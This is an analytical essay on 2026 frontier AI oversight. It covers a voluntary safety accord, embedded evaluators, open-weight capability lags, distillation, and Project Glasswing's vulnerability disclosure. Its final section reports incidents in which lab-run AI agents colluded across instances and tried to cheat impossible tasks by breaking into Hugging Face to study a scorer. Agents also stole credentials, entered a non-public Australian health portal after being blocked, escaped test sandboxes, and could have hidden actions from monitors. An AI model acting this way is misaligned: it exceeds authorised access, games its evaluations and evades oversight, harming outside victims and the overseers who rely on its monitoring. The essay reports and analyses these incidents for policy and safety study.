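The Accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review notes that it has no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise the companies. The Accord doesn't specify who counts as independent, what auditors must test, or whether anyone has to publish the results. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

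In the earlier example, the penalty had to exceed $80 million to deter a company that cared only about money. The Accord imposes no penalty except embarrassment, and there may be little of that if the audits stay secret. The commitments cover how companies supervise themselves. They don't require any company to slow down, or specify what the others should do if one goes ahead with an unsafe model.

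Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign the accord, and neither did the executives who attended from the chipmaker AMD and the software company Palantir, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon had joined the 2023 and 2024 commitments and have published safety policies, so a missing signature does not show that a company is careless. No Chinese or European developer signed either, although the Seoul list had included both.

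### What the signatories have done since

Anthropic was the first to act. On 15 October it began giving a METR team access comparable to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models.

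Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the redacted material. The two seem to have bargained over these terms. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The other evaluators have less freedom so far. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological section of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

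OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names the outside groups Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says the groups receive whatever each assessment needs, which can include source code, training data and unfinished models. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for doing well at tasks.

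Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the terms of one of these agreements. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Their access has set limits, but Apollo may describe those limits publicly, which is valuable because readers of a favourable report can then learn what the evaluators were not allowed to see.

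The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the scheme falls short of Altman's September promise to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-like access. OpenAI instead presented the assessments as support for its weaker commitments under the Accord. If a four-month project for a few teams becomes permanent, it may still grow into what Altman promised. If it doesn't, OpenAI will have dropped the stronger pledge within months of making it and kept only the weaker one.

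Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI are harder for outsiders to judge. The Accord does not require them to name their auditors or publish what the auditors find, so a company that has set up all four layers and one that has done nothing could look much the same. Wang and colleagues had the same problem when they scored the 2023 pledges.

OpenAI already faces legal action that does not depend on the Accord. In November, California sued the company over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control in 80 incidents. Courts can impose penalties that the Accord lacks, but they usually act only after something has gone wrong, whereas the timing condition requires a response before serious harm.

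That same month, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Congress make much of this compulsory. Companies would have to assess risks and accept tests, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and to control the pace of frontier development more generally. He still thinks a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely, though after February's change of policy the company itself would decide when that point had been reached.

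In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included everyone. If so, his objection is to pausing alone, and better verification could address it. If not, no amount of coordination would make Anthropic pause while it believed it could build AI safely.

Mowshowitz supports the proposed legal requirements but worries that they would have little force. He doubts that anyone could write a risk-report rule that xAI or Meta could not easily game. Even a careful company may treat a legal duty as paperwork. Anthropic, for example, wrote a safety framework to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate document.

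## How long a lead lasts, and what it can buy

A careful company that slows down, as Amodei proposes, uses up part of its lead over developers who carry on. Containment through better defences depends on that lead. If careful developers reach a dangerous capability several months before anyone else, they can learn what it makes possible and help people protect themselves before it spreads. This works only if those protections can be put in place before the lead runs out.

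### Why the largest developers get there first

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain why careful developers might expect such an interval. As chips get cheaper and training methods improve, the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls, so more developers can afford that level (the access effect). The same improvements also let the largest developers build more capable models with the money they already spend (the performance effect). Dangerous new abilities therefore tend to appear first in the models of a few large developers and spread later. Pilz and colleagues recommend that those developers test for such abilities and share what they find, and that governments prepare defences or slow the spread of the most dangerous abilities.

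In the simplest case, the leader has *R* times as much compute (processing power) as a follower, and progress halves the compute needed for a given capability every *h* months. The follower then reaches the leader's present level after

$$\text{lead} = h \times \log_2 R$$

months. If the leader has eight times as much compute, the follower has to wait for three halvings, which takes a year if each takes four months. Giving up half its compute would cost the leader only one of the three halvings.

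The formula assumes that the follower works alone. A follower who copies the leader's results arrives sooner, and one who steals the model weights could have the same model within days.

### Estimates of the open-weight lag

The gap between closed and open-weight models is a natural measure of the lead, because nobody can enforce safeguards on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed models on average since January 2026.

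Epoch combines many benchmark results into one score per model. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. To test this, Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This test is generous to open models. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months.

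Even six months may understate the lead. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. The leading closed developers also don't always release their best models, and the comparison leaves out models that outsiders can't test.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in hacking, where the lag bears most directly on defence. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, from exercises that a technically minded beginner could solve to ones that need an expert. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

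AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks. One requires 32 steps to break into completely, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far there as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore gives the lag as 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 for open-weight models from January to September 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks, and none of the networks has active defenders.

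The followers were also much cheaper to run. On tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task and the comparable Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, so an attacker who waits a few months could make many more attempts for the same money.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a later figure of 6 to 7 months for the gap on cyber tasks, based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in October 2026. That is too close to AISI's range to show whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

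| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

A short lag can still mean a large difference in ability, because the leading models sometimes improve suddenly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026), a joint British and American test, found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest closed models. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, had reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2 in its own assessment. This is consistent with a lag of 4 to 7 months. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest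 advances in hacking that AISI had ever measured, and the open-weight models had caught up only with earlier closed models. AISI warns that its result does not predict when open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Containment depends on the lead of careful developers over careless ones, which none of these figures quite measures. Some open-weight developers are fairly careful, and a careless developer may be American and keep its weights private. Careful companies may have almost no lead over a defector of that kind. In Epoch AI's data, Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, scored about the same as the model OpenAI had released that April.

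### How much of China's progress comes from following

A December 2026 ChinaTalk analysis argues that Chinese developers would slow down if American ones did, because much of their progress depends on American progress. Many people assume instead that Chinese developers would continue at roughly the same rate and eventually take the lead.

It starts with Epoch's finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. It then turns to an estimate by IFP, the think tank whose work on DNA screening came up earlier:

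1. The top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capability has grown with compute in the past, this should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months.
3. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, recovers about 6.5 of those months for the Chinese companies.

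That leaves 6.5 months, close to the lag Epoch observed. ChinaTalk concludes that China is 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work.

ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider behind the leader faces less wind. Distillation is only one form of drafting. A Chinese company can also wait until American developers have shown that a training method works, or buy the same training data for much less a few months later. Its employees may hear about new research from former colleagues, and spies may steal unpublished work.

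American companies are trying to stop the distillation by hiding their models' full reasoning and looking for customers who seem to be harvesting it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the harvested data by 90% to 99%. But resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Coding is particularly hard to protect because a customer's own computer usually carries out the edits and tests that Claude requests, so the customer can see every action even if the reasoning is hidden. One campaign, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, involved 151 million exchanges aimed at software engineering and other long tasks.

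The estimate is weakest at its third step. IFP had little evidence on the value of distillation, including experiments that DeepSeek ran with its own R1 model, and other estimates vary considerably. ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole is worth more than 6.5 months. It also thinks the real American lead is about two months longer than Epoch's estimate, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The headline figure of 6 to 7 months excludes those two months. If it should include them, IFP's calculation and Epoch's observation agree so closely partly by luck.

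### What slowing down would cost

ChinaTalk considers two ways American companies might slow down. One is to restrict what goes into new models, for example by limiting compute or the use of AI to automate research. This would shrink the United States' lead, but ChinaTalk doubts that the lead would disappear.

The formula for the lead shows why. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if it gives a lead of 13 months, each doubling adds 3.25 months. The table applies this to several cuts in American compute. Nobody knows whether drafting gains Chinese companies a fixed number of months or closes a fixed share of the gap, so the last two columns are based on different assumptions about it.

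| American compute given up | Remaining advantage | Lead without drafting | Lead if drafting always recovers 6.5 months | Lead if drafting always recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| A quarter | 12 times | 11.7 months | 5.2 months | 5.8 months |
| Half | 8 times | 9.8 months | 3.3 months | 4.9 months |
| Three quarters | 4 times | 6.5 months | None | 3.3 months |

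Giving up a quarter of the compute shortens the lead by about a month. Giving up half leaves a lead of three to five months, which might be too short to do much with. The calculation also assumes that the past relationship between compute and capability will hold. If AI systems begin to do most AI research, the same amount of compute could be worth many more months, and limiting that research would shorten the lead by more than the table shows.

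The other way is to keep building models at the same rate but hold each one back for longer before release. Suppose an American company now releases each new model two months after building it, and Chinese companies match it seven months after release, which puts them nine months behind the company's internal work. If the company waited another six months to release, Chinese companies that relied on copying would be 15 months behind. They could match the model sooner on their own, in about 13.5 months. The company's internal lead would therefore grow from nine months to 13.5, even though the gap between the products on sale would shrink from seven months to 5.5.

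This example is too simple, because Chinese companies would combine copying with their own work, and spies do not have to wait for the release. ChinaTalk claims only that delays would probably sustain the true gap and might widen it. American companies would also lose sales during the delay, though ChinaTalk does not expect all those sales to go to Chinese competitors.

The opposing view is that caution lets careless developers take the lead, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its pledge to pause. The table partly supports this, since a deep enough cut could eliminate the lead, and so would a cut that came just as China obtained many more chips. ChinaTalk's calculation also compares only two countries, so it doesn't apply to a careful company that slows down while an American rival with similar compute does not. That is why Amodei wants the law to cover every American frontier company.

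The argument that caution hands over the lead is much stronger against halving compute than against requiring tests. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that many proposed rules are cheap. They would require the largest companies to disclose their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if they could. None of this takes a noticeable share of a company's compute.

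Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a "widely accepted industry technique" and objects to American companies describing it as theft. It was responding to a White House memorandum, bills in both houses of Congress and a joint effort by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop the practice. This is an academic's position, not the government's, but the state newspaper China Daily has been similarly suspicious of Amodei's plan. American restraint therefore seems unlikely to persuade Chinese companies to hold back, and if they slowed down, it would be because they had less to copy.

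### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic tried to use a lead to improve defences. It had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it believed could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave access to organisations whose software many others rely on, instead of selling it to everyone (Anthropic, 2026). These organisations included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation.

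By late May there were about 50 partners. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, and the partners were to repair their software before then. Anthropic admitted in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such models.

Within a month they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Some fixed theirs quickly. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

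Anthropic also searched open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Progress there was much slower. The May figures come from Anthropic's update and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from a later count by Anthropic (2026).

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
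|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Checking and fixing flaws had become harder than finding them. Somebody has to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity, write a report, and then design and test a repair. Anthropic hired six security firms to do the checking, but by November they had reviewed only 6,376 of the possible flaws. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to write patches.

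Between the two counts, maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month. At that rate, they would need almost four years to patch the remaining 4,458 flaws that Anthropic had reported, even if it reported no more.

That may be too pessimistic, because more than 3,000 of the reports went to maintainers without an outside check, and some will be false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used tool cURL, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, he judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

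The same article reports a harsher assessment by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. He examined Anthropic's public ledger, which lists 7,349 findings, and found that 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn another 419. He counted only 217 of the remaining findings as fixed, about 4%, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 629. VulnCheck had noticed a similar mismatch earlier, when the dashboard showed 421 patches and the ledger 202. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) acknowledges that the company had been counting many duplicates as reported flaws and has now removed them. On either count, maintainers had fixed only a small minority of the flaws.

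Garrity also argues that Anthropic has shifted the work of checking onto the volunteers it promised to help. Anthropic has responded by spending more on the later steps. When it expanded the project, it said it would steadily move its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them, and getting the patches installed. It has since released a scanner that maintainers can use themselves, though they still have to sort through the results.

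### Repair time against the lag

The lead is more than long enough to patch a single serious flaw. Anthropic says a patch takes two weeks on average, and the usual practice is to keep the flaw's details secret for up to 90 days. Even 90 days is shorter than four months, the low end of AISI's range.

The queue of flaws waiting for patches takes too long to clear. By 2 November, almost seven months (the top of AISI's range) had passed since Glasswing launched, and about seven in eight of the reported open-source flaws still had no patch. Defenders may have more time than that, since nobody knows when an open-weight model will match Mythos Preview. A founder of Z.ai predicted in June that China would have such a model before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*.

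A patch also protects only the people who install it, and publishing one shows attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model built working attacks from eight of them without human help. It did the same with eight of 21 patches to the core of Windows, without the source code. Open-weight models can already do some of this. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, after Mozilla published the fixes in its code but before users received them. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) describes a Google finding that at least one criminal group no longer needs a human to turn a new patch into an attack.

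So once a flaw has a patch, defenders face a second, much shorter race to install it before attackers exploit the flaw. Browsers that update themselves overnight are usually patched in time, but hospitals that must test every update against their equipment often are not. Microsoft issued about 100 security fixes a month in 2025 and more than 5,100 between January and mid-November 2026, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). NIST, the American standards institute, can no longer add technical details to every report of a new flaw, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026).

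The share of flaws patched makes defenders' position look worse than it is, because attackers use very few flaws. Hackaday notes that only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026 were on the American government's list of those that attackers are known to have exploited. If defenders could tell which few hundred flaws attackers would use, they could repair them all within months. But the list covers past attacks, from when finding a usable flaw still took skill. Attackers with a model like Mythos Preview could exploit many more.

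The lead seems to have protected people who use software from well-staffed companies and accept automatic updates. It has done much less for people who depend on volunteer projects or old devices, and a determined attacker will look for them.

### Tiered access to Astra

OpenAI restricted access to GPT-6 Astra in a different way. On 1 September 2026 it named Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for hacking, the highest in its safety policy. It limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026). Two days later it began a wider release. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a limited set of organisations got the model first and paying ChatGPT users soon afterwards, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI plans to relax those limits for more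 defenders over time.

Anthropic withheld the whole model from the public, while OpenAI sold its model and withheld one ability. Tiered access like OpenAI's lets a company earn money from the model at once, without denying a biologist or an accountant a useful tool because hackers might want it too. But it relies on the model's refusals. A hacker who gets around them has the ability OpenAI meant to keep for its testers, whereas nobody outside Glasswing could try to trick Mythos Preview.

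Tiered access probably also preserves less of the lead than withholding a model. Chinese companies can study how the public version of Astra writes software even if it refuses to attack anything, and much of hacking is software work. They could learn nothing directly from a model they could not use. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind on hacking. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Kimi's developer, Moonshot, of distilling Anthropic's models. If he is right, Moonshot could copy what Anthropic sold to the public but not what it reserved for its partners. That would be some evidence for ChinaTalk's view of delayed releases, though Moonshot also had far less compute, which could help explain the gap.

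Neither method works for long with an open-weight model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai gave vetted security partners two weeks to evaluate GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights, which is about the time it takes to patch one serious flaw. Once the weights were public, Z.ai could not restrict anyone's use of the model. Moonshot has also published the weights of Kimi K3, and TechInformed reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in government tests.

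Defenders can use open-weight models too. During the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Delangue is probably right about companies like his own, which have skilled engineers ready to respond. The critic's point applies to most other organisations, which need a lead the most.

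### Why biology is harder

Early access to a model is more useful for defending software than for defending against disease. People wrote the software and can change it, often with help from the same model that found the flaw, but they can't patch the human immune system in the same way.

Suppose a careful company discovered that its new model could design a dangerous virus, and gave the model to vaccine makers six months before anyone else had a similar one. The vaccine makers would not know which of many possible viruses to prepare for. Even if they guessed correctly, a vaccine would probably not be ready in time. The first COVID-19 vaccines to complete large trials were authorised about eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. That was by far the fastest vaccine development in history, and it still took longer than any of the measured lags for open-weight models.

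The findings would also stay dangerous. Anthropic can publish the details of a software flaw once most people have installed the patch, and other programmers can learn from them. A virus design doesn't become safe to publish after a certain date, so a defender who shares it with enough laboratories to prepare a response also gives more people the chance to leak it.

A lead is still useful in biology. Developers could use it to warn governments, which could start stockpiling protective equipment or installing air filters, though that takes years rather than months. The software that screens DNA orders can be improved fastest. After Microsoft's researchers found that AI could disguise toxic proteins, they kept the method quiet for about two years, which gave them time to help repair the software. But they were lucky to have that long. AISI measured only hacking and warns against applying its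 results to other abilities, so nobody can assume that the next dangerous discovery in biology will come with even a 4-month lead.

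## The 2026 agent break-ins: when careful companies were the source

A lead gives defenders time to prepare for dangerous AI from developers who are behind, but in 2026 some of the danger came from the leading companies. AI agents are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, using tools such as a web browser. Agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to enter. All three companies had published safety policies and joined the 2023 White House commitments.

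### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability, and ran the agents in environments it believed were sealed off from the internet.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

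The agents broke into Hugging Face on Saturday 11 July and were active there until 13 July. They took passwords and other credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said the company had found the intrusion earlier that week and reported it to law enforcement. The company could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not whose they were.

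The next day, OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attacker had reached its data. On 19 July, OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert about agents inside its network. While investigating, staff found some Hugging Face credentials, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its attacker had taken them. This was how OpenAI learned that its own agents were probably responsible (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). It announced this on 21 July.

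### Warnings before the break-in

In late May, more than six weeks before the attack, an internal OpenAI team noticed agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission, according to the company's technical report. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff traced it to the hacking test. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test.

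On 5 July, after agents overloaded an internal service, responders found that the agents had taken control of it. OpenAI shut the service down, made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

If 27 June counts as the first detectable sign, OpenAI had 14 days to respond before the break-in began on 11 July. Detection and attribution took almost no time, since the alert came from OpenAI's own network and staff quickly found the cause. But OpenAI did not stop the test for good until 19 and 20 July, about 23 days after the alert. It missed the timing condition by about nine days, even though it only had to switch off its own test. Unlike North Korea's neighbours, which had good evidence but no safe way to act on it, OpenAI could have acted safely but didn't recognise how serious the evidence was.

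OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, it could have responded earlier to some of these signals. It says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand the significance of the agents' messages. No outsider has publicly checked this explanation. Wijk and colleagues had to leave OpenAI's own investigation out of their review, and nearly all the records they read were from 7 July or later.

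### Twelve weeks before Australia heard

An OpenAI agent had already entered an Australian government website on 18 June (19 June in Australia). OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending as part of an internal test. When one health agency's site blocked its access to some data, the agent turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and read files there that were not public. The portal held no individual medical records, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen personal information.

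The government did not notice the break-in. OpenAI found it on 11 August while reviewing its records, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). The company took another month to tell anyone in Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI explained the delay by saying it was "validating and investigating the facts".

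According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), documents released by the Australian parliament show that OpenAI emailed its warning on 10 September to an inbox where the public can report security flaws. Nobody looked at it for almost 36 hours. Government staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived, about three months after the break-in.

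Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay and the use of a public mailbox. His government set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether anyone had committed a crime. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) adds that the investigation will examine why the government's systems missed the intrusion.

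### Other companies, and many more victims

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. The Ukrainian regional news site bzh.life reports in *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (2026) that Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies during a hacking test in May. It calls this the first known case of its kind, though Anthropic's earliest such test was a month before.

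In late July, OpenAI (2026) said it had found a small number of other cases, in which its models had used accounts on outside services. By 23 October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Many of these cases may have been minor, since OpenAI said in July that it knew of nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack.

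OpenAI's longer list also doesn't mean that it is the least careful company. It searched the records of billions of agent runs, and a developer that didn't search its records would have nothing to report.

### How long detection took

The table counts days from the start of each break-in.

| Break-in | Detection | Attribution | Company tells the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11 July | About 2 to 4 days by Hugging Face; 8 days before OpenAI's alert | 9 days | 9 days |
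| Australian Medicare portal, 18 June | 54 days by OpenAI; never by the government | 54 days | 84 days |
| Anthropic's three cases, from April | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google's three cases, May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The range for Hugging Face comes from its statement on Thursday 16 July that it had found the intrusion "earlier this week". The alert on the eighth day was about OpenAI's own network, and staff did not connect it to Hugging Face until the ninth day.

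These delays were tolerable because the agents did little lasting damage. Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials, and it found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models. Australia lost control of some file names and aggregate statistics. The agents also had the narrow aim of passing a test.

An attacker who wanted to do harm would have had plenty of time. According to Willison's timeline, the agents went from a first foothold at Hugging Face to full control of several groups of its servers in under 13 hours. If that access had been enough for serious harm, defenders would have had about half a day to respond, and even the fastest detection in the table took about two days. The attack began on a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. That could cut detection time to under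 13 hours, but it wouldn't help a victim like the Medicare portal, where no alarm went off.

Anyone outside the company would also take longer to identify the source than the table suggests. OpenAI could search its own records for a match. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server among the attacker's traces and might eventually have worked out the source by itself, but on 16 July it still did not know whether the attacker was using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model that had none. A few days of that uncertainty could be dangerous between states, because a government that found unknown AI agents inside a military network might well blame a hostile power and retaliate before the company responsible had checked its logs.

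### Who did the detecting

On a favourable reading, these incidents show careful companies responding well. OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack a day after discovering it, let outside researchers read more than a thousand unedited records, and told victims about intrusions they had not noticed. The Medicare case is the best evidence for this view, because Australia did not know that anyone had entered the portal and OpenAI could probably have kept quiet without being caught.

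The less favourable reading is that containing the attack depended heavily on outsiders and luck. Hugging Face detected the attack on itself, and OpenAI made the connection only because Hugging Face had already cancelled the stolen credentials. The attack may also have ended without anybody stopping it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. But Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs had stopped early on 12 July, for reasons they could not determine. If Hugging Face noticed the intrusion on Monday 13 July or later, most of the attackers may already have gone.

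The less favourable reading seems right about detection. OpenAI did discover the Medicare break-in, but through a review it began after the Hugging Face attack. If Hugging Face had missed that attack, OpenAI might have had no reason to search its old records, and the Medicare break-in might have stayed unknown to both sides.

The companies' disclosures give the favourable reading stronger support, though outsiders had to press for details. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more information and that neither company had yet given the exact date of the attack. Five days later, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted Hugging Face's long account with OpenAI's short one. OpenAI published its full report on 26 August.

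The independent review has weaknesses too. OpenAI chose its scope and could remove any non-public information, though Wijk and colleagues say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also admit they worried that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of their wording. They stand by their findings. But reviewers who depend on a company's goodwill for access will probably be somewhat gentler than an official accident investigator.

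Safety controls at other companies also hindered the victim. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but they refused because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying malicious code from an attacker writing it. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers. OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack with their safeguards turned off. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted defenders, but this came after the attack and solves the problem for only one company.

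### Pauses and a shelved release

By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. In August it also paused some frontier training while it moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

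These measures did not prevent a repeat. In September another OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet, and the company paused training of its most capable models. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Shelving the release is probably the clearest example of a careful company bearing a cost, since OpenAI gave up sales of a finished product.

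OpenAI paused training for only 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause*. In November it arranged for METR to examine its largest reinforcement learning run, so frontier training was under way again well before December. Eleven days is less than a tenth of OpenAI's lead over open-weight models, even if that lead is only four months. If those models were its only competition, OpenAI could have paused for much longer and stayed ahead. But its closest rivals are other American companies, which may be only weeks behind or already ahead.

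OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents try to escape from its restricted environments. Some escaped and reached the live internet. The company says it fixed the weaknesses and found no easy way for agents to escape while hiding from its monitors.

That reassurance depends on the monitors working. On 22 October METR and Redwood reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, companies also have to train models not to try to break out, and an 11-day pause gives them very little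 time to do that.

### Accidents in the probability of failure

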